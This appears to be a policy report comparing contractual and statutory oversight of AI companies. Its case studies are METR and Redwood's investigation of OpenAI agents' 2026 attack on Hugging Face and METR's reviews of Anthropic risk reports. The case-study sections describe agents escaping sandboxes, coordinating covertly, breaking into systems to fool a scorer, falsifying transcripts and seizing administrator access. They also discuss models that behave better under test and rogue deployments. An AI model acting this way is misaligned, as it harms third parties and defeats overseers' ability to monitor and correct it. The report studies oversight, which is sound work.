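# Contractual oversight of AI companies and how it handles unforeseen AI misconduct

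## Where an overseer's power comes from

Some of the bodies that oversee AI companies enforce a law, as the European Union's AI Office and American state attorneys general do. Others can look inside a company only because the company agreed to it. These include a non-profit group that tests a model under an agreement with its developer, a security researcher who reports flaws for a reward, and a government institute that examines models with the developer's permission because no statute entitles it to. When an AI system causes harm in a way that nobody thought to write down beforehand, what an overseer can do depends heavily on where its power comes from. This question became urgent after a series of incidents between July and September 2026 involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision), including the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing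 AI models.

A *regulator* is a public body whose powers come from law and bind a company without its consent. A *contractual overseer* is a person or body, private or public, whose powers over a company come only from an agreement with that company. A government institute that tests models by agreement is therefore a contractual overseer, even though it is a public body. *Unforeseen misconduct* is harmful behaviour by an AI system that the relevant contract or law did not name in advance.

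### Power conferred by law

A regulator's powers come from the law, so it cannot look into anything that alarms it. A federal agency in the United States "literally has no power to act" until Congress authorises it by statute, a rule that the U.S. Supreme Court (2022) repeated in a dispute over campaign loans. The Federal Election Commission had written a regulation to implement one section of a statute, and the Court reasoned that if the section was invalid, so was the regulation. Adler (2024) sees the Court paying more and more attention to whether Congress granted the power that an agency wants to use. People sometimes call a regulator's powers "inherent", but they are inherent only in the sense that the company cannot withhold them.

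Conferred power can still be extensive. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, gained its enforcement powers over providers of the most advanced models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act (European Commission edition), and it can also demand access to the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to cover source code, the model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would track the inspection. A company that intentionally or negligently refuses either demand risks a fine under Article 101 of the same edition of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever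 is higher.

Each of these powers has conditions. A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, and the Commission can ask for information beyond the provider's required documentation only where it needs it to assess compliance with the Act. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, but only on a prima facie finding that the provider infringed the Act. It must therefore connect any harm to a duty, which is easier when the duty is broad. The Act's requirement to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" may well cover a failure that nobody listed. A *general power* is a legal power defined by a broad standard rather than a list of events, and it is the law's main means of dealing with unforeseen misconduct. The company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before any fine, and the Court of Justice can then review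 the fine and cancel, reduce or increase it.

American regulators may also need a jury trial before they can make anyone pay a penalty. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for securities fraud in its own in-house proceedings, because the defendant had a right to a jury. In June 2026 the Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's penalty orders, including one of about $57 million against AT&T over customers' location data, on the ground that the orders are not binding. The Congressional Research Service notes in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) that a carrier that declines to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department proves the case afresh in a trial where the carrier can have a jury.

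An overseer's power also depends on its staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by the think tank Pour Demain that the AI Office's projected staff and budget look inadequate for its coming enforcement work. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Regulators with large caseloads choose which cases to pursue. For example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces U.S. law against workplace discrimination, received 79,896 charges in fiscal year 2000, found reasonable cause in 8,248 and filed 291 lawsuits, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002).

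### What a contract can give, and what it cannot

In an agreement, the company can promise the overseer access to its models, records and staff. It can permit the overseer to publish a report, though the company often keeps a *redaction right*, which lets it remove non-public information. It can promise a fee or a reward. Either side may have a right to terminate, but this helps the overseer only if its departure would embarrass the company, because an overseer who leaves also loses its access. The two can also agree to arbitration, in which a private adjudicator settles their disputes.

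Courts enforce such promises. In the United States, a judge can order a reluctant party into arbitration it agreed to. But the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Waffle House* that arbitration "is a matter of consent, not coercion," so the wording of the agreement determines which disputes go to arbitration.

A contractual overseer cannot issue a subpoena, impose a fine or order a company to withdraw a model. If the company breaks its promise, the overseer has to ask a court or an arbitrator for a remedy, and the ordinary remedy for breach of contract is money to cover the loss. An evaluator loses very little money when a company refuses to hand over a set of logs. The parties could agree beforehand on a fixed payment for refusal, but common-law courts are wary of enforcing a sum that works as a punishment.

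The overseer also has no contractual power over anyone outside the agreement. Under the rule of *privity*, a contract generally binds and benefits only its parties. In *Waffle House*, an employee named Baker had agreed with the restaurant chain to arbitrate disputes. The EEOC, which had signed nothing, sued over his treatment and sought relief for him personally. The Court let the suit proceed, writing, "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty." By the same reasoning, an AI company cannot use its agreement with an evaluator to block action by an attorney general, and the evaluator cannot enforce that agreement against outsiders. If an agent built by one company damages a second company's systems while running on a third company's servers, an agreement with the developer gives the evaluator no right to the other two companies' records.

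A person harmed by an AI agent has less power than either the evaluator or the company because she did not sign their contract. She generally cannot require the evaluator to investigate, the company to cooperate, or anyone to publish the result. She may be able to enforce the contract if the parties intended it to benefit her and gave her the right to do so. She may also be able to sue the company in tort, the law of civil wrongs, which does not require a contract, but she would have to obtain the evidence through a court at her own expense.

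### Who decides what the agreement leaves open

No one drafting a contract can list every way an AI system might misbehave. Economists call an agreement that does not specify what happens in every situation an *incomplete contract*, and they have worked out its consequences in some detail.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties write down, and residual rights, which are all the rest. *Residual control*, the right to decide whatever an agreement leaves open, belongs to the asset's owner. In their example, a publisher hires a printer for a set number of copies, then learns that a further run would be profitable. The contract doesn't cover one, so the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens.

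Their formal model has two dates. At date 0 two firms sign a contract, and the manager of each firm *i* then makes an investment *aᵢ* that no contract can specify. At date 1 each firm takes an action *qᵢ*, too complex to describe at date 0 but clear enough once events have unfolded. Manager *i* receives the benefit

*Bᵢ*[*aᵢ*, *φᵢ*(*q₁*, *q₂*)],

where *φᵢ* combines the two firms' actions, so that each manager has a stake in what the other firm does. The owner of firm *i* has the right to choose *qᵢ*. Grossman and Hart assume that both sides see the same facts at date 1 and can bargain without cost, so they reach an efficient choice whoever owns what. Ownership determines who does well out of the bargain. The managers foresee this at date 0, and it distorts how much they invest.

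Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, makes the same point with a power plant that locates beside a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but the contract cannot list every impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, high-ash coal is cheaper to produce, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. The plant has no good alternative and must pay the mine to switch. If it had bought the mine at the start, it could have ordered the switch. Hart's 1990 paper with John Moore extended the model to many assets and many workers. By Hart's account, they also found that one owner should hold assets that are worth more together, and that indispensable people should own the assets.

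In AI oversight, the AI company takes the place of the mine. It owns the model and the logs, while the evaluator has whatever access is granted by the *scope clause*, the part of the agreement that sets out which questions, systems and dates the overseer may examine. When a failure falls outside the clause, the company decides whether an outsider sees the records. Under Grossman and Hart's definition, an owner keeps every right of use except those it has voluntarily given away and those that the government or someone else has taken by force. A contractual overseer relies on rights the company has given away, whereas a regulator relies on rights taken by force. An evaluator can hardly use the textbook solution of buying the company, but it can negotiate at the outset for some residual control, such as the right to decide whether a new kind of failure is in scope.

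The same problem arises between a developer and its AI system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a designer who trains a system by reward has in effect written it an incomplete contract. Designers cannot think of every circumstance, adding detail takes effort, and known techniques cannot teach some of what people value. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system scored highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also compare a robot and a human worker, each rewarded only for moving boxes across a room, when a vase is in the way. The worker walks round it because courts, custom and her reputation supply a term that the contract lacks, while the robot, without that background, ignores the vase. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable,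 and largely unavoidable." Developers now train models on enormous amounts of human writing, which ought to supply some of the background the robot lacks, but this did not prevent the incidents of 2026.

Courts and arbitrators can also fill gaps in an oversight agreement, and parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose for an adjudicator who will know more later. An arbitrator can read a vague scope clause broadly, but under *Waffle House* an American court has no authority to compel arbitration of an issue that the agreement does not cover.

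Oversight differs importantly from the economists' model, in which both firms see what the contract left out. After an AI failure, the company may be the only one that knows there is anything to discuss. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list private information among the reasons contracts are incomplete, since a party that knows about a missing contingency may keep quiet to avoid revealing what it knows. Even if the company and the evaluator were both well informed, their bargain would serve the two of them, and the people harmed would have no say in it.

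The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole criticized the theory, arguing that parties who can foresee what they stand to gain or lose can design a contract that does as well as a complete one, even if they cannot describe the events themselves. According to VoxEU, their argument led Hart to turn most of his later research away from residual control. The argument seems less damaging here because it requires a company and its evaluator to put probabilities and values on failures that neither can yet imagine, and it is hard to believe that they could.

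### An illustrative example

The numbers here are illustrative and come from no real case. An AI system fails in a way that lies outside the scope clause, and the evaluator asks to investigate. Letting the evaluator in would cost the company 10, counting staff time, exposed secrets and embarrassing findings. Refusing would cost it 6 in reputation. The company admits the inquiry only if

reputational cost of refusal + legal penalty for refusal > cost of disclosure.

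A company that would lose 6 by refusing an overseer access and 10 by granting it will refuse. A legal penalty of 5 for refusing raises the loss from refusal to 11, so the company grants access. The European fine for denying access to a model is a real penalty of this kind.

The result is fragile. If the company expects to pay the penalty only with probability *p*, its expected loss from refusing is 6 + 5*p*, and it complies only when *p* is above 0.8. The penalty could therefore have no effect if the regulator is too short of staff to pursue most refusals. If a confidentiality term stops the evaluator from telling anyone that the company refused, the 6 shrinks towards zero and a penalty of 5 is far too small. Disclosure probably also harms the company most when the failure was worst, so unless the reputational harm from refusing rises with the severity of the failure, voluntary admission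 will tend to fail in the cases that outsiders have most reason to examine.

An enforceable contractual payment of 5 would have the same effect in this calculation as a statutory penalty of 5, provided the company had agreed to it before it knew what it might want to hide.

### Drafting, enforcement and legitimacy

Three questions apply to every overseer of an AI company: how its powers were drafted, how they are enforced, and what makes the overseer legitimate.

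Drafting covers the scope clause and the *trigger*, the event that must occur before a duty or power takes effect. A trigger that lists particular kinds of incident will miss new kinds. A broad trigger leaves room for dispute over what it includes, and whoever makes the final decision in that dispute holds the residual control.

Enforcement determines what happens when the company refuses to comply. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to put the decision into effect. An evaluator entitled to examine "any serious incident" has formal authority, but it has little real authority if it hears about incidents only from the company.

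An overseer's legitimacy depends partly on its independence from the company. When the European Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, it must consider any contracts they had with that provider, or any other, over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but European law treats the agreement that gives a contractual overseer its access as a reason to examine its independence more closely. Legitimacy also depends on consent. The company has consented to a contractual overseer, but the people affected by its systems may not have, whereas a regulator can claim some public consent because a legislature gave it its powers.

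The last part is accountability, meaning who can challenge the overseer when it gets something wrong. The English Court of Appeal's *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987) concerned a body that policed company takeovers in the City of London and claimed to rest on consent alone. Lord Justice Lloyd described a scale, with bodies that have statutory power at one end, which courts can review, and private arbitrators with contractual power at the other, which they can't. For bodies in between, a court should look at the nature of the power. The Panel was reviewable because the City was "not a club which one can join or not at will" and the Panel worked as part of a governmental scheme backed by statutory penalties.

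In 1992, however, the Court of Appeal held that it could not review the disciplinary committee of the Jockey Club, which ran British horse racing, as Oxford University Press's *Chapter 15 notes on key cases* record. The club's powers did not come from statute, and the barristers' chambers 5RB, in *R v Disciplinary Committee of the Jockey Club, ex parte Aga Khan*, trace its position to the licences and permits it issued. *Judicial Review* (2026), an article in the *Modern Law Review*, adds that people generally cannot use the judicial review procedure to challenge how individuals and corporations exercise contractual discretion, although the same legal grounds may apply in other proceedings. A private evaluator with a contract looks much more like the Jockey Club than the Panel. Someone who believes that the evaluator went easy on an AI company would probably need a private-law claim against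 it, and privity makes a contract claim hard to bring.

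## METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

On 29 July 2026, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to investigate an attack that OpenAI's AI agents had carried out earlier that month. Both groups are private non-profits that study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, and both were contractual overseers. They knew very little about what had gone wrong when they made the agreement, while OpenAI already knew a good deal.

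### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the agents in closed test environments and left out some of the safeguards used in its public products so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. From 8 July, agents got out of these environments and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and took private data and code, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and a few ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

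OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

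OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems, where agents had by then gained administrator control of a computing cluster. While following up that alert on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

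There had been earlier warnings. By OpenAI's account, agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May, and late that month an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service, and OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of it. The company repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before the agents began to get out again. It concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

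### The seven questions

The agreement allowed METR and Redwood to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only in tests?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
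6. Did different instances of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym exercise contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions closely follow a framework that METR had just published for investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The question was reasonable, and the answer was largely yes. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited as the exercise requires, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The question also suited OpenAI, because an answer that points to the test draws some attention away from the model, although OpenAI had chosen the test and the conditions in which it ran.

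The scope clause handled unforeseen misconduct well in one case because the questions ask about broad kinds of behaviour. On their last visit, the investigators discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, the records of what each agent did and reasoned. An earlier automated search for deception had missed this. The falsification was in scope whether or not anyone had foreseen it on 29 July, because question 5 covered concealment of any sort.

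### What was out of scope

Every other question was out of scope. The agreement dropped three questions from METR's framework: whether the misbehaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators also could not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report or in the talk OpenAI staff gave on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference.

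Wijk and colleagues could not follow up several leads. An OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many of them acted on requests that other agents posted, but the investigators could not look into this. OpenAI had also switched off, for the test, the filters it normally runs to block dangerous cyber activity. The investigators thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but assessing this was outside their remit. They also could not investigate whether the agents had attacked other targets for reasons unconnected with Hugging Face, or whether the research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release, might still influence its products, for example by generating training data for other models.

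OpenAI also set the period in scope, from 26 June to 13 July. Some accounts give a narrower period. Greenblatt (2026), a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives 7 to 13 July. The difference mattered little in practice because virtually all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigators saw one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI says it wiped an earlier message board. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps between that transcript and the wipe.

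The end date mattered more. OpenAI said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July, and both Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support this. But agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. OpenAI describes this activity as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face breach, but it also says that the agents that regained administrator access on 19 July used material that earlier agents in the incident had left behind.

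Leaving out those six days also made the answers about the earlier days less reliable. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, and by then agents had held permissions that would have made it fairly easy to edit or delete messages, including old ones. Wijk and colleagues judged tampering unlikely because the attempts they could see had failed and the agents had little need to delete anything, but they had no transcripts from the later period to check this. They had been asked to establish whether agents had concealed their actions, but could not see the days when agents had the most power to do so.

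### How the investigators obtained their evidence

The original plan allowed for two days at OpenAI's offices, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts that it had selected and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and a much fuller copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they said that they could not reach confident conclusions.

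OpenAI then invited them back. On 3 August they asked for a broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble all the data.

On their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators devised a test of whether their data was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and at first the investigators could trace only three of those to agents in their transcripts. They reported in their next draft that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

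OpenAI invited the investigators back again for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts. It had chosen the first batches by searching for signs of intrusion, but this time it used a simple search meant to catch every agent that had used the main message board in the incident period, much as the investigators had proposed. The earlier batches brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and believed that agents in their set had written another six. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. The rest was missing because some transcripts stopped early and resets of the test environment had erased parts of others.

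This sequence is the best evidence in favour of the arrangement. The investigators had no evident right to a second or third visit, and their report describes both as invitations. But their drafts disclosed how incomplete the data was. After the first draft, OpenAI gave them more time with the data they already had, and after the second it supplied a much fuller set, though the questions and the dates stayed the same. OpenAI may have wanted a better answer, since its own investigation was still going on. But a published statement that it had handed over less than a third of the relevant record would have embarrassed the company, and this probably helped. In the terms of the earlier numerical example, the drafts increased the reputational harm OpenAI would suffer by refusing.

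OpenAI kept full control of other evidence. The investigators could not search its systems directly and had to request each dataset. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers who had volunteered time during a busy period. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. For parts of the technical account, they relied on timelines published by OpenAI and Hugging Face. At least once, they could not confirm a detail in their draft because they were no longer in the building.

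The investigators also could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. This is credible, since OpenAI says it ended all training and use of the model on 25 July, four days before the agreement. OpenAI had a good safety reason for doing so, and it is hard to see the decision as a move against the investigators. Still, losing access was a major limitation. With the model, they could have changed the instructions, or replaced the impossible tasks with possible ones, and seen whether the behaviour changed. Supervised access might have been feasible, but that was OpenAI's decision because it owned the model.

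### Free computing and an unreliable assistant

Three people working for six days each had to review about 70 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

METR's policy is to take no payment from a company for an assessment of this kind, but to accept free use of the company's models. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text they could process, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. The value of the credits is a minor concern, because the investigators could spend them only on the investigation. Their dependence on OpenAI is more serious, because they could not have analysed 1,300 transcripts in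 the time they had without the credits and the higher limits, and OpenAI could have withheld either.

The investigators' AI assistant, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, its analysis did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive in submitting malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the case, it suggested that the first analysis had made the behaviour sound too worrying. Another analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and a third invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

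The investigators saw no specific sign that the model had lied to them, but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred." Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports their concern that relying on the model could weaken the investigation. They correctly point out that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available, but OpenAI also decided how much time they had. A longer investigation with more staff could have checked far more of the model's work.

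### Control over the published report

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could describe the main terms and scope of their engagement. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report, whether or not publishing it would do harm. Almost everything METR and Redwood learned at OpenAI was non-public, so this redaction right covered nearly all of their findings.

OpenAI used the right mostly to protect intellectual property. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report to the company. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others, marking each paraphrase with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some quantities, some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and part of a method for estimating how much agent activity was missing from the transcripts. The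 context about training and use bears directly on question 1. OpenAI disclosed in its own report that it had trained the model for persistence and collaboration among agents, so the company decided what to release on this subject and where to release it.

The investigators had one useful protection, a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let the text acknowledge the cut, readers would have learned from this statement that something was missing, but not what it was. The protection also depends on the investigators' judgement of what was important and their willingness to raise the alarm about a company whose cooperation they wanted.

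OpenAI also commented on the drafts, sending feedback, redactions or edits on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August. In response, the investigators made corrections and changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". They could not respond to OpenAI's technical report because they did not see it before it was published alongside their own on 26 August. OpenAI could take account of their findings in its report, and it says that their work informed its analysis.

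### What the investigation added

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were looking for information about an automated scorer, so that they could fool it. The agents' written reasoning showed that they expected this scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining the test answers improperly. OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so an agent could have submitted the answer and passed. Until late August, the usual explanation for the attack was that the agents wanted the answers, but the investigators found that they had worked out how to generate these within hours of finding each other.

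Platformer acknowledged in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that it had repeated the earlier explanation since the attack began. That explanation persisted. OpenAI's report, published the same day as the investigators', describes agents that inferred Hugging Face might host solutions relevant to their tasks. A day later, Jackson and Ford (2026) still wrote in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the agents had attacked to obtain the answers.

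The investigators also found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, were falsified and contained results that the recorded commands had not produced. Every case they found was a small and obvious test, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer, not people. At least 20% of the agents expressed interest in tampering with their records in some way. This matters for any future overseer because the investigators' whole method relied on such records. They thought successful large-scale tampering was unlikely because they had seen no half-successful attempts, but they could not rule it out.

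They also described how some agents assigned tasks to others, and how some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances in order to gather information for the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. Many had recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. An automated search found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

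Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's report left out the prompt it had given the agents. The investigators did not reproduce the prompt either, but under question 2 they reported that OpenAI had instructed each agent to use only one specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. So the agents had not simply misunderstood a vague request.

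OpenAI was the first to make public some of what the investigators saw. In an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that the investigation began a week before the Black Hat talk, where OpenAI made several disclosures. The investigators do not know what made a large share of the agents stop at the same moment early on 12 July, though they suspect that some outside process killed them. The agents that stopped included all eleven that the analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. The stoppage did much to slow the attack before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

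For matters outside the agreement, the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account, including for the missed warnings in May and June, the later takeover of its research systems and the adequacy of its repairs. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike did so as an expert retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers. OpenAI's admissions about missed warnings are easier to believe because they are unflattering, but outsiders can't tell from them whether it missed others.

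### The dispute over independence

The most telling evidence about the investigators' independence is a footnote in their own report. Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from sharing information about such incidents. They also knew that a harsh report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in. They say these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process," but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

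The investigators' candor about this gives readers a reason to trust the rest of the report, but it also confirms the central worry about contractual oversight. OpenAI did not need to threaten them, because they already knew that companies could decline to invite them next time and chose their words with that in mind. Readers can allow for the disclosed incentive, but they cannot tell which sentences it changed.

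Critics focused on the investigation's limits. Fortune's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026), which also draws on Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, asked why OpenAI had allowed only six days on site, restricted the inquiry to the Hugging Face attack, withheld the main model, and not preserved about 10% of the agents' logs. The last question goes slightly beyond the evidence. About a tenth of the activity was missing from the investigators' data, but they estimated that resets had destroyed only 3 to 4% of it, and they could not tell what had happened to the ends of the transcripts that stopped early. Jackson and Ford called the new details of the incident scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

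Some online critics went further and objected to calling the report "independent". They argued that no other industry would use that word for a report that the company under investigation could redact, written by people who relied on the company's goodwill for data, computing power and future invitations. In their view, OpenAI got credit for outside scrutiny while avoiding most of the risk. One critic thought the investigators should have asked OpenAI to extend the dates under review once they saw that the agents had begun coordinating earlier, and should have withdrawn publicly if it refused. Another wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

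Defenders of the arrangement can point out that OpenAI tripled the time on site and eventually provided nearly all the relevant transcripts with their reasoning intact, while its staff were still dealing with the incident. Platformer notes that the company had no obligation to publish in this detail or to let outsiders in. The investigators called the exercise an "excellent precedent", although by their own account they had a reason to be encouraging. If they had walked out, they would have lost the third visit, when they discovered the falsified transcripts and obtained a nearly complete record.

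The agreement does not seem to have stopped the investigators from giving their own views afterwards. In her personal essay, which Platformer quotes, Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" and warned that agents might soon be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. The investigation's scope did not include checking whether agents had left such a presence in OpenAI's systems between 13 and 19 July.

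The critics are right about who controlled the investigation, but the defenders have a good case that its answers are reliable. The investigators tested the data themselves, published the weaknesses of their own method, and reached conclusions that were mostly unflattering to OpenAI. Their answers to questions 3 to 6 deserve a good deal of confidence. But their analysis was much more independent than the choice of what to analyse. A state attorney general who wanted the records of those six days could try to subpoena them, and a reporting law might oblige a company to disclose an incident. METR and Redwood could only ask for information, and they had already agreed not to ask for anything beyond the seven questions.

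The agreement may also set a precedent that hurts future investigators. After a similar incident, a company could offer seven questions and a two-day visit, keep a full redaction right, and point out that METR and Redwood accepted those terms from OpenAI.

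## METR's agreements with Anthropic

METR had been checking the safety claims of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for nine months before the incidents of summer 2026 became known. Most of that work consisted of scheduled reviews, in which METR assessed a report by Anthropic arguing that its models posed little danger. When Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, it and METR had to write a new agreement.

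### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself. METR's first review, in October 2025, covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that either model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR agreed that the risk was low and found the redactions justified on balance. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might be doing "instinctual" reasoning towards bad ends without this being obvious from Anthropic's tests, although METR thought this unlikely.

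The second review, in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw the unredacted report and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. It also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

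METR also reviewed each of the report's five redactions. It thought publishing the removed passages would have harmed Anthropic in some way without telling the public much more about the risk. It accepted Anthropic's stated reasons for four of the redactions. For the fifth, which Anthropic had made for "public safety reasons", METR suggested that Anthropic should also have cited operational security. Readers cannot check a redaction themselves, so they benefit from a reviewer who has seen the full text.

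In May 2026 METR gave a less favourable review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic had based the argument partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It said that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

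Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR wrote a second review that anticipated the changes. METR published both reviews and advised readers to rely on the first, which assessed the report as originally submitted. It had done the same in March. Publishing both is a sensible precaution, because otherwise a company could correct its text after a bad review and the public would see only the good one. The verdict had little other visible effect. Opus 4.6 had been on the market for months, and METR could publish its criticism but could not order Anthropic to withdraw the model or run a better survey.

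Anthropic also influenced what METR reviewed. The February report depended heavily on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other joint work. But Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated better terms for a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a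 small rogue deployment but could not make it hard to shut down.

The companies could approve or refuse the release of their non-public information, but had no right to approve the report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. In some earlier arrangements, METR needed a company's approval to publish at all.

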